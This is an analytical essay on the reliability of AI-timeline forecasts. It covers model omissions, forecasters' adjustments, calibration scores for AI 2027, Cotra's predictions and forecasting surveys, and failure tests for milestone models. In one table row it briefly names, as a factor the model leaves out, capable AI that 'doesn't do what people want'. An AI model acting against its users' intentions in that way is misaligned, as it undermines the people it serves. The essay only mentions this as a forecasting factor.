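Forecasters can also use a milestone to mark where a model stops being reliable. According to AI Futures Project, neither Davidson nor Epoch AI, which built GATE, claims that their model is good at describing the period after AI fully automates AI research, although both models produce results for it. The limitations that Epoch AI lists in *GATE* help to explain why. GATE ignores the effect of AI on research outside AI. Under many settings, including this effect would make growth hyperbolic and future consumption unlimited, which GATE's planner can't handle. GATE already has some limits on growth, such as energy and the heat from computing, but Epoch AI would probably have to add more to include the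 effect. GATE's results for the years after full automation therefore leave out a major cause of faster growth.

Other warnings concern mechanisms that the model leaves out. Epoch AI separates these from uncertain parameters, because varying a parameter can't show the effect of a missing equation. For example, GATE combines chips and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), whom Epoch AI cites, found that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. GATE's default requirement for full automation is 10^36.5 effective FLOP. If physical runs stopped growing at those sizes, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining 5.5 to 8.5 orders of magnitude, unless AI made up part of the gap by using more computation on each task.

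A list of omissions is more useful if it includes the direction of the error each one causes. The table shows some omissions that AI Futures Project named in August 2026.

| Missing from the AI Futures Model | Likely effect of including it |
|---|---|
| Data that improve more slowly than algorithms | Later Automated Coder |
| Capable AI that reasons badly about what is true or doesn't do what people want | Possibly later Automated Coder |
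| Rumoured untapped gains from pretraining, the first stage of training | Faster progress in 2026 |
| AI that designs and produces chips | Shorter takeoff from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| Research steps that must happen one after another | Fewer very short takeoffs between the same milestones |

Such a list can include only what the authors have thought of. Until the August version, the model left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI with new algorithms during takeoff. Adding it made takeoff somewhat slower, and the authors said there might be similar things they hadn't thought of yet.

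Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios and warn that they are not predictions. They use them to compare the consequences of different assumptions, so neither 2.4% nor 15.4% growth in 2030 would refute the scenarios. But someone could still test how the model turns assumptions into results. If people used AI for 12% of labour tasks with the productivity gains of the substantial scenario, and GDP was not close to 8% higher, the model would have failed.

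### Turning a warning into a number

In December 2025, Lifland adjusted the model's output to account for his doubts about the model. He moved the median by about a year and a half, to mid-2032, and the 90th percentile by 23 years, to 2085. He also raised the chance of a takeoff from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automated chip production and wider economic automation.

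Lifland defended the later median by arguing that a similar adjustment seemed to have worked before, when he moved the *AI 2027* model's later date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030. He intended a smaller correction this time because he and his colleagues had tested the new model better. If 2030 means mid-2030, the earlier correction was about 18 months and the new one was almost the same length, though it fell from about 40% of the wait to about 30%.

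One precedent is weak evidence for any particular size of adjustment, and this one has since become doubtful. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and by their definition such an AI is also an Automated Coder. If they are right, the December 2025 adjustment moved the forecast in the wrong direction. The 2030 date for a superhuman coder may be too late as well, although that milestone also requires the AI to be very fast and cheap to run.

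In December 2025, Kokotajlo instead accounted for his doubts by keeping the model's median but making both very early and very late dates more likely. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. The project's record somewhat supports widening a forecast instead of shifting it, because past errors don't show that unknown mistakes usually make a forecast too early. Lifland moved his dates later by years during 2025, then earlier in 2026.

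In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident, and cut it to 60%. He also cut the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, which roughly doubled the probability of a later date. He had named the rumoured pretraining gains as a reason to expect faster progress in 2026, and he expected more spending on AI than the model assumed. But other unknowns led him to forecast a later date, and the November evidence suggests that this adjustment was also in the wrong direction.

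Halstead also changed individual simulations of the takeoff from an Automated Coder to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. To allow for automated chip research and production, he capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with equal probability for each of the four options. An eight-year takeoff would therefore stay at eight years half the time and otherwise shrink to five or two. To allow for steps that can't happen in parallel, he gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months.

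Halstead wrote that automated chip production would make takeoffs of more than five years "quite unlikely", but the maximum takeoff lengths he set only halve the probability of such takeoffs, because half the simulations have a maximum of ten years or none. If the model gave them a 40% chance before the change, they would still have a 20% chance after it. Someone who accepts his argument could reasonably impose shorter maximum lengths more often.

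The outcome of one milestone can't show whether an adjustment was the right size, because a forecaster can be right by luck. Forecasters could learn more by publishing both the model's probabilities and their own for many results due within months, such as the next score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and then checking which set was more accurate.

### What climate economists do beyond observed temperatures

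Climate economists have argued for decades about using formulas outside the observed range. Their models use a damage function to convert warming into lost output, and economists have to apply it to temperatures no modern economy has experienced. GATE is also an integrated assessment model, a type of model that links a physical or technical process to the economy.

Martin Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, showed how little present conditions tell us about the far end of such a function. In William Nordhaus's DICE model, losses rise roughly with the square of warming. Weitzman added another term, where T is warming in degrees Celsius:

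share of output left = 1 / (1 + (T / 20.46)^2 + (T / 6.081)^6.754)

Without the last term, this is close to the usual function. The following table gives the share of output lost with and without it.

| Warming | Loss with the usual function | Loss with Weitzman's extra term |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3°C | 2% | 3% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

The two damage functions agree at roughly 1.5°C of warming, which is about how much the world has warmed so far. Weitzman chose the extra term so that losses would reach half of output at 6°C, a figure based on his own judgement. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*, Robert Pindyck (2013) objected that modellers had invented their damage functions with no basis in theory or data. He preferred to ask directly how likely a catastrophe was and how bad it might be, because a detailed model could make guesses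 look like knowledge.

Weitzman's comparison also works for coding uplift. In Kokotajlo's simple model, uplift starts at 2x in August 2026, and uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. If people instead always keep doing the tasks that took 10% of the original coding time, uplift can never exceed 10x. In the next table, both paths start at 2x and initially grow at the same rate.

| Date | Steady doubling of uplift minus 1 | People keep 10% of the work |
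|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| January 2027 | 3.0x | 2.9x |
| June 2027 | 5.0x | 4.4x |
| November 2027 | 9.0x | 6.1x |
| April 2028 | 17x | 7.6x |

The steady path passes Kokotajlo's 20x threshold soon afterwards, but the other path never does. Current uplift estimates range from 1.04x to 4x, so nobody could tell the two paths apart before late 2027. A forecaster who published only the first column would hide this uncertainty.

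But AI forecasters can learn from new data much faster than climate economists. The two uplift paths separate within about 15 months, whereas waiting for 6°C of warming to choose a damage function would be slow and disastrous.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

On 16 August 2026, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible. They had earlier implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about the question, and some of them had assumed that no slowdown would happen. They considered a conditional forecast more informative than guessing how likely different slowdowns were.

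Anyone planning a career or a budget needs the overall probability, which depends on the chance of a slowdown:

overall chance = chance without a slowdown × probability of no slowdown + chance with a slowdown × probability of a slowdown

For example, Halstead gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 if there is no slowdown. If a serious slowdown has a one in three probability and would cut the chance to 15%, the overall chance is 45%. A reader who treats the published 60% as an overall forecast is assuming that nobody will slow development.

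The condition was already failing when the authors stated it. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, explains that OpenAI had found its new model, Astra, extremely good at hacking and wanted to tighten security and run more safety tests. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

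These pauses provided almost no evidence about whether the AI Futures Model was right. They lasted a few weeks at one company, while Kokotajlo's simple uplift calculation gave a wait of 21 months. A 10% error in the doubling time would change that wait by two months, so nobody could detect a short pause's effect on the final date. Rodriguez also points out that a company that holds back gives its rivals time to release better models and win customers, which makes long voluntary pauses less likely.

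A long pause would be more serious. If an Automated Coder hadn't arrived by the forecast date, the forecasters could say that the condition had failed, and critics couldn't show that the model would have been wrong without the pause. Rerunning the same model with the computing power that companies actually used would avoid much of this problem. AI Futures Project made this easier in August, when its model began explicitly simulating the leading company's training runs. It made the change partly to help predict the effects of a policy that reduced the available computing power. Even during a pause, forecasters could then compare the capability the model predicts from the reduced computing power with what AI could actually do.

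Some forecasters give dates that assume no deliberate slowdown in AI development, but are also trying to bring one about. If they succeed, nobody will find out whether their dates were right. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 "without any slowdown interventions", and recommends working for a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. He was replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

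### Recording how each stage could fail

Kokotajlo came close to a usable procedure in December 2025, when he listed what would change his mind over the following year. He would move his forecast earlier if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it grew twofold or less. Fourfold growth from about $20 billion would bring revenue to about $80 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue alone had passed $65 billion by the end of July, which favoured earlier dates. His rule would have been easier to check if he had also stated whose revenue counted and how far he would move his forecast.

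A fuller record would cover five things for every stage of a model:

- the range of values that people have observed
- the distance from the present value to the threshold
- the mechanism most likely to change along the way
- the point at which the measure stops working
- a dated observation that would show the model had failed

The next table fills this in for the August uplift model and the two steps that follow from it. The failure tests are illustrations, and the forecasters have not committed to them.

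| | Uplift goes from 2x to 20x | AI replaces a company's coders | AI matches the top researcher's taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed range | 1.04x to 4x, depending on the source | None | Expert level on checkable tasks, in one preliminary result |
| Distance to threshold | 4.25 doublings of uplift minus 1 | The last 5% of coding work | About a fourfold gain per experiment, from median to top |
| Mechanism likely to change | The remaining tasks are the hardest for AI | Nobody is left to catch AI's mistakes | Some choices take months to prove right or wrong |
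| Where the measure stops working | Too few engineers agree to work without AI for comparison | Uplift becomes infinite when people do no coding | Experts can't reliably grade judgement better than their own |
| Observation that would show failure | From December 2026 to October 2027, uplift minus 1 less than doubles or grows more than sixteenfold | In mid-2028, uplift exceeds 20x but AI can't complete a month-long project alone | At the end of 2027, AI still chooses worse experiments than a median researcher |

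The first test covers ten months, over which the August model predicts that uplift minus 1 will grow fourfold. If it only doubled, the doubling time would be ten months instead of five, and an Automated Coder would arrive around early 2030 instead of spring 2028. If it grew sixteenfold, the doubling time would be two and a half months, and AI would already have passed 20x by October 2027. Because the test measures growth, it would still work if both studies exaggerated the gain from AI by the same proportion.

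Both studies have to use the same method. The August model put uplift at about 2.5x in November 2026, but Anthropic staff said in METR's polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Without a test agreed in advance, a critic could reasonably call this a failure of the model, and a defender could reasonably reply that the polls covered all kinds of work and that METR gave them little weight.

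The second step needs its own test because uplift doesn't measure whether AI can work without people. Evidence for the third step is limited and mixed. AI Futures Project reports a preliminary result from P-Zero Research, an organisation that tests AI, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But in METR's November tests, AI showed weaker judgement than skilled people when designing evaluations. Kinniment and colleagues, who reported those tests, also warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

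A single surprising result doesn't refute a model that gives probabilities. Forecasters should therefore define failure as results to which the model assigns a low probability, for example below 5%, and publish those probabilities beforehand.

### Whether disclaimers protect a model from refutation

A critic could say that enough warnings make a model impossible to refute. The modellers can attribute a late arrival of AI to missing data or a pause, and an early one to the pretraining gains they mentioned. They can also change a threshold, as Kokotajlo did in AI Futures Project's April 2026 update. A reader of the project's December post asked whether anyone could test the model before an Automated Coder arrived or 2031 ended, and wanted smaller milestones with forecasters' names attached.

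Waiting for data may not be enough, as another exchange in the comments on AI Futures Project's December post shows. A commenter asked whether results from 2026 would make the forecast less uncertain, and the project replied that they should on average. But evidence for a later date could make the forecast more uncertain, because the possible dates would spread over more years. Slow progress in 2026 could therefore widen the forecast and make it even harder to refute.

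The reply to the critic is that honest warnings narrow a forecast's claim but leave it testable. METR's investigation at Anthropic tested one such claim in November 2026, when its findings implied a speed-up to which the August model had assigned a probability of less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues wrote that the model had been wrong and began looking for the reason. Their warnings did not excuse the result, because the model had produced a probability for a specific quantity at a specific time.

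This defence doesn't apply to vague warnings. An appeal to "unknown unknowns" can justify almost any adjustment, and no observation can show that there were none. A warning about data shortages is better if the forecaster states which data will run short, how much that would delay a milestone and when the shortage should become visible.

People outside the companies also need access to the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x six weeks before METR's report, but outsiders can't determine its size from published data. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic's McCandlish as accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

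Figures on real work, such as those Naam took from OpenAI and Google, are easier to use in a public test, but the companies choose which tasks to count and when to publish. If a test depends on a number that only one company can see, the forecaster should arrange access for an independent evaluator before the test date.

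## What past forecasts show about calibration

Showing that a forecaster is well calibrated takes many forecasts with clear results. If a forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 90% chance when the true chance is 70%, nine or more will still happen about 15% of the time.

Milestone forecasts provide far fewer results. The first Automated Coder will arrive only once, so its arrival can't show whether 30% was the right probability beforehand. Many forecasts also concern dates too far ahead to score yet. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

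Even a near-term forecast can be hard to score. Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this will prove clearly false by mid-2027, but says public evidence could arrive late if companies don't release their strongest models. The probability Anthropic had in mind was also unclear, because some of its statements sounded more confident than others.

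Readers can also judge a forecast by the wrong number. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers for comparing the most likely year in the group's old forecast with the median of its new one. When the project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, that alone will not show that either was badly calibrated.

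### How ten successes can count as one

Suppose a forecaster predicts whether AI will pass a stated score on each of ten benchmarks within a year. If general progress is fast, AI will pass all ten, and if it is slow, AI will pass none. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between "fast" and "slow" has a 50% chance of getting all ten right. If the results were independent, someone tossing a coin for each benchmark would have a 1 in 1,024 chance.

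If the results are independent, a skilled forecaster who is right 90% of the time is 357 times as likely as the coin-tosser to get all ten forecasts right (0.9^10 / 0.5^10). If one trend decides all ten results, the ratio is only 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5), the same as for a single correct forecast.

Real benchmarks fall somewhere between these extremes. For n results with an average correlation of ρ between them, a standard approximation is:

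effective number of results = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten results with a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Successive milestones are correlated too. If growth in computing power stalls, an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably both be late, and a forecaster who gets both dates wrong for that reason has made one mistake rather than two.

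### How *AI 2027* compared with events

*AI 2027* gave specific numbers for 2025 but no probability for each one, so nobody can calculate a calibration score from them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the group wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He thought specific hypotheses were useful even when each was unlikely.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the pace of actual events with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 1x means events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5x means they moved half as fast. Overall, progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The table gives some of the results behind that figure.

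| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% depends on how the project averaged its results. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The project averaged within categories first so that computing power would not dominate, and got 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Averaging by category is reasonable because the project's main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, but it lowers the grade by at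 least nine points.

The accuracy of *AI 2027*'s time-horizon forecast depends on which version is used. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as on a central path from the *AI 2027* model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the faulty graph the project originally shared.

Faulty tests may partly explain the SWE-bench miss. OpenAI later audited the 27.6% of the benchmark's problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The problems with faulty tests make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything correctly but failed every faulty test would score about 84%, just under the prediction.

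The pace for AI's effect on software research was much lower, at 17%. In a reply on Second Thoughts, someone who is apparently one of the scenario's authors wrote that this was mostly because they had revised their estimate of the starting level. They wrote *AI 2027* before METR published its finding that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. AI Futures Project told a reader that the authors later decided the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the year.

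By November 2026 this prediction looked much better. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would speed up software research 1.9x by the end of 2026, and METR's findings at Anthropic implied a speed-up of about 1.7x. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, and METR's is very uncertain, but the grade of 17% in early 2026 was clearly a poor guide to where the same measure would be within a year.

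In August 2026, AI Futures Project raised its overall grade to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. But it had changed what it graded. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data, and graded AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. Dropping the SWE-bench prediction would tend to raise the grade, and dropping the computing predictions would probably lower it. We can't tell how much of the rise came from faster progress without a grade for the same predictions on both dates.

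The biggest error in the August comparison was in public salience, or how much attention people pay to AI. *AI 2027* predicted a rise, but the survey used for grading showed none. The project suspects it chose a poor measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. That may be right, but a forecaster who changes the measure after a miss should still count the miss. *AI 2027* also predicted that in mid-2026 the Chinese government would be merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing computing power, and the project found no sign of this.

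Kokotajlo uses the grade to make a new forecast. *AI 2027* has coding automated about 21 months after publication. At 75% of that pace, it would take 28 months, until mid-2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months, until early 2028. This assumes that real progress stays at the same percentage of the scenario's pace, even though the scenario has progress speeding up sharply as AI takes over research. The project's earlier estimate, based on 65%, gave a date about half a year later once it allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff.

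### Cotra's predictions for 2025 and 2026

In December 2024, Cotra registered predictions for the end of 2025 in a survey run by AI Digest. In Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she overestimated AI's scores on almost every benchmark but badly underestimated revenue. She expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be about $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion.

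Part of the revenue miss came from the survey's starting figure of about $4.5 billion, which was out of date. A friend of Cotra's put the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. If Cotra had applied the same growth to that figure, she would have predicted about $24 billion, still a fifth too low.

Her predictions for the end of 2026 include percentiles, which makes them easier to score. She put combined revenue at $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. The latest reported figures for Anthropic and OpenAI alone add up to about $135 billion, so her estimate will probably be too low for a second year, though the total will probably be well within her range. She also predicted that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 167 in September, so the best score had risen by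 13 of the expected 15 points with almost four months left.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits its author's median forecast of 24 hours for METR's 50% time horizon. By early March she considered that forecast much too conservative, and she guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's spring measurement can't settle which forecast is closer because it was at the limit of what METR's task suite can measure.

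Cotra also chose ten tasks. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do each of five of them by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives their status on 13 August, which she judged with help from two AI models.

| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Task with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
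| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent 4-minute film: close | Make a festival-quality film of over 10 minutes: not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure: not done |
| Maths | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper for a top journal: ambiguous |

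She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but the number of tasks completed is almost exactly on schedule. If each unfinished task had a constant monthly chance of being done, her probabilities implied that AI would have done about 3.1 of the easier tasks and 0.6 of the harder ones by mid-August. The table shows two or three of the easier tasks done and none or one of the harder ones. Her impression of speed comes partly from the maths results, where AI systems scored full marks at the Olympiad and settled more than a dozen open questions. She also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

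Her less likely predictions will be much harder to judge. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. If it isn't, the result will favour a forecaster who said 1% by a factor of only 1.1, because that forecaster gave it a probability of 99% and she gave it 90%.

### What larger groups of forecasters missed

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses all 421 entries in the AI Digest survey, in which Cotra came third. Most respondents with AI experience had worked in the field for five years or less, and half of all those surveyed expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

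| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

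The median benchmark forecasts were good and did not consistently err in one direction. The revenue forecast was nearly 50% too low, even though the forecasters expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else. They also overestimated public concern, as Cotra and *AI 2027* did. But the poll counts only the problem each person considers most important, so it can miss rising concern about AI among people who worry more about something else.

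Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For these three forecasts it is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3, or about 0.26. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better.

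Forecasts from 2022 were much too cautious about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 172 questions from a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. The next table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
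| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results alone favours the experts by a factor of two to four. Together they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65 if they were independent, but all four reflect faster progress in language models, so the true factor is probably much closer to that of a single result. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

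The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were at least 30 times too high. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat that rule.

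The Forecasting Research Institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has already made a similar error. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that the leading earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was too low, but with so few problems, the margin of error for the share of such problems GPT-5.2 can solve runs from about 12% to 62%.

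Wording can cause errors in reporting forecasts as well as in making them. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its first LEAP report because of a question that asked panellists to predict the panel's later judgement. Such a prediction is different from a probability that something will happen.

### Older forecasts and the ones people remember

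Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s by comparing computers with the brain. AI Futures Project thinks that they and Hans Moravec did well compared with their contemporaries. For Moravec, that depends on which forecast is counted, since he first said 2010 and later 2040. Nobody can score Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts until AGI arrives or the 2020s end.

How much an accurate forecast shows about the forecaster's method also depends on who else was forecasting. If 100 people in 2000 had each picked a year at random from the next century, about three of them would have picked 2027, 2028 or 2029. Someone looking back for accurate forecasts would find those three and might credit their method. The same search would leave out failed forecasts, such as the economist Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would be able to do any human work within 20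 years.

Selection also affects more recent records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents Kokotajlo through a 2021 post that correctly predicted much of the next few years of AI. He expected US limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI that could beat people at the game Diplomacy in 2025, and both came in 2022. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, which did not appear. The post is impressive evidence because he published it in advance. But few people would have gone back to it if it had failed, so his later forecasts will probably do somewhat less well.

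Lists that include failures are more informative. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which it marks as mostly false. It also includes a 60% forecast that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, but none did. Well-calibrated forecasters miss four in ten of their 60% forecasts, so we would need the rest of that forecaster's record to judge whether 60% was too high.

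Surveys avoid some of this selection because they record everyone's answers before the outcomes are known. In 2016, the research group AI Impacts asked 352 AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance by about 2061. That date was 2060 in its 2022 survey and 2047 in its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The 2016 group also expected AI to write high-school essays by about 2026, but chatbots were writing passable ones by early 2023.

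Forecast dates depend on how a question is phrased as well as how it defines the milestone. Researchers who estimated the probability of reaching a milestone by each of several years implied later dates than those who estimated the year by which each of several probabilities would be reached. A well-considered forecast should be the same either way, so the difference suggests that many respondents had no settled probabilities to report.

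A forecast can also describe the causes of progress well and still give a poor date. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra's 2020 report with anticipating the AI boom and the importance of scale, but says its date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. With new inputs, Davidson's related model gives a date about ten years earlier than before. But until AGI arrives, we can only compare these old forecasts with newer ones.

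### Research on long-range forecasting

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more. He found that many past forecasts were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and most studies had no simple baseline to show how difficult the questions were. He concluded that these records gave little evidence for or against long-range forecasting.

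Philip Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues had better data in *Long-range Subjective-probability Forecasts of Slow-motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). They scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. The experts estimated the probability that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that their borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time.

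The study shows that some knowledge can remain useful over decades, but its questions were deliberately about things that rarely change. If five countries in 100 change their borders, someone who always predicts no change is right 95% of the time but misses all five cases of interest. Milestone models predict rapid, unprecedented change, so the study's result doesn't directly apply to them.

### Whether the revisions were predictable

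A forecaster's revisions can be tested before any milestone arrives. If someone gives an event a 60% chance today and expects to give it 70% next month, they should already give it more than 60%. Expected changes should cancel out:

present probability = average of possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is

For example, a forecaster at 60% might have a 60% chance of seeing news that raises the forecast to 80%, and a 40% chance of seeing news that lowers it to 30%. Upward revisions are more likely but smaller, so the average is still 60%.

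The next table applies this idea to dates for AGI, which here means a Top-Expert-Dominating AI. AI Futures Project published the figures up to January. The April figures are derived from the shift of about 1.5 years that it reported.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August 2025 (Kokotajlo) | End of 2029 | 2033 |
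| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo moved his forecasts earlier again in August and November 2026. Starting with his February 2025 move from 2027 to 2028, he revised his forecast later four times and then earlier three times. Someone who always guessed that his next revision would go the same way as the last would have been right five times out of six. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence that he was slow to take in new information.

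The test is also less reliable for medians than for probabilities. Suppose AGI has the same 13% chance of arriving every year. Its median date is then always about five years away, and each year without AGI moves that date a year later. This drift is predictable even though the forecaster has made no mistake. But it can't explain most of the 2025 revisions, because Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years in nine months and Lifland's about three and a half.

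Those revisions came mostly from corrections to the group's models, and a single correction can change a forecast in several steps. The two forecasters also share data and code, so Lifland's revisions are not an independent check on Kokotajlo's. The change of direction in 2026 is evidence against a lasting bias towards early dates, which looked plausible at the end of 2025. A clearer test would use probabilities for a few fixed dates, recorded every month even if the forecaster had not changed their mind.

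### What short-run accuracy says about later stages

People who predict benchmarks well don't seem to agree about the longer-term future. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100.

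Two forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland, who expects good benchmark results to lead fairly quickly to the automation of research, and Erdil, who thinks benchmarks are much weaker evidence about real work. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts supports their estimates of the trend but can't show which of them is right about real work. Accurate forecasts of revenue or of AI's measured effect on research would be more useful, because they test predictions about AI's practical effects. None of these records tests forecasts of the takeoff from a Superhuman AI Researcher to artificial superintelligence.

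The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1.
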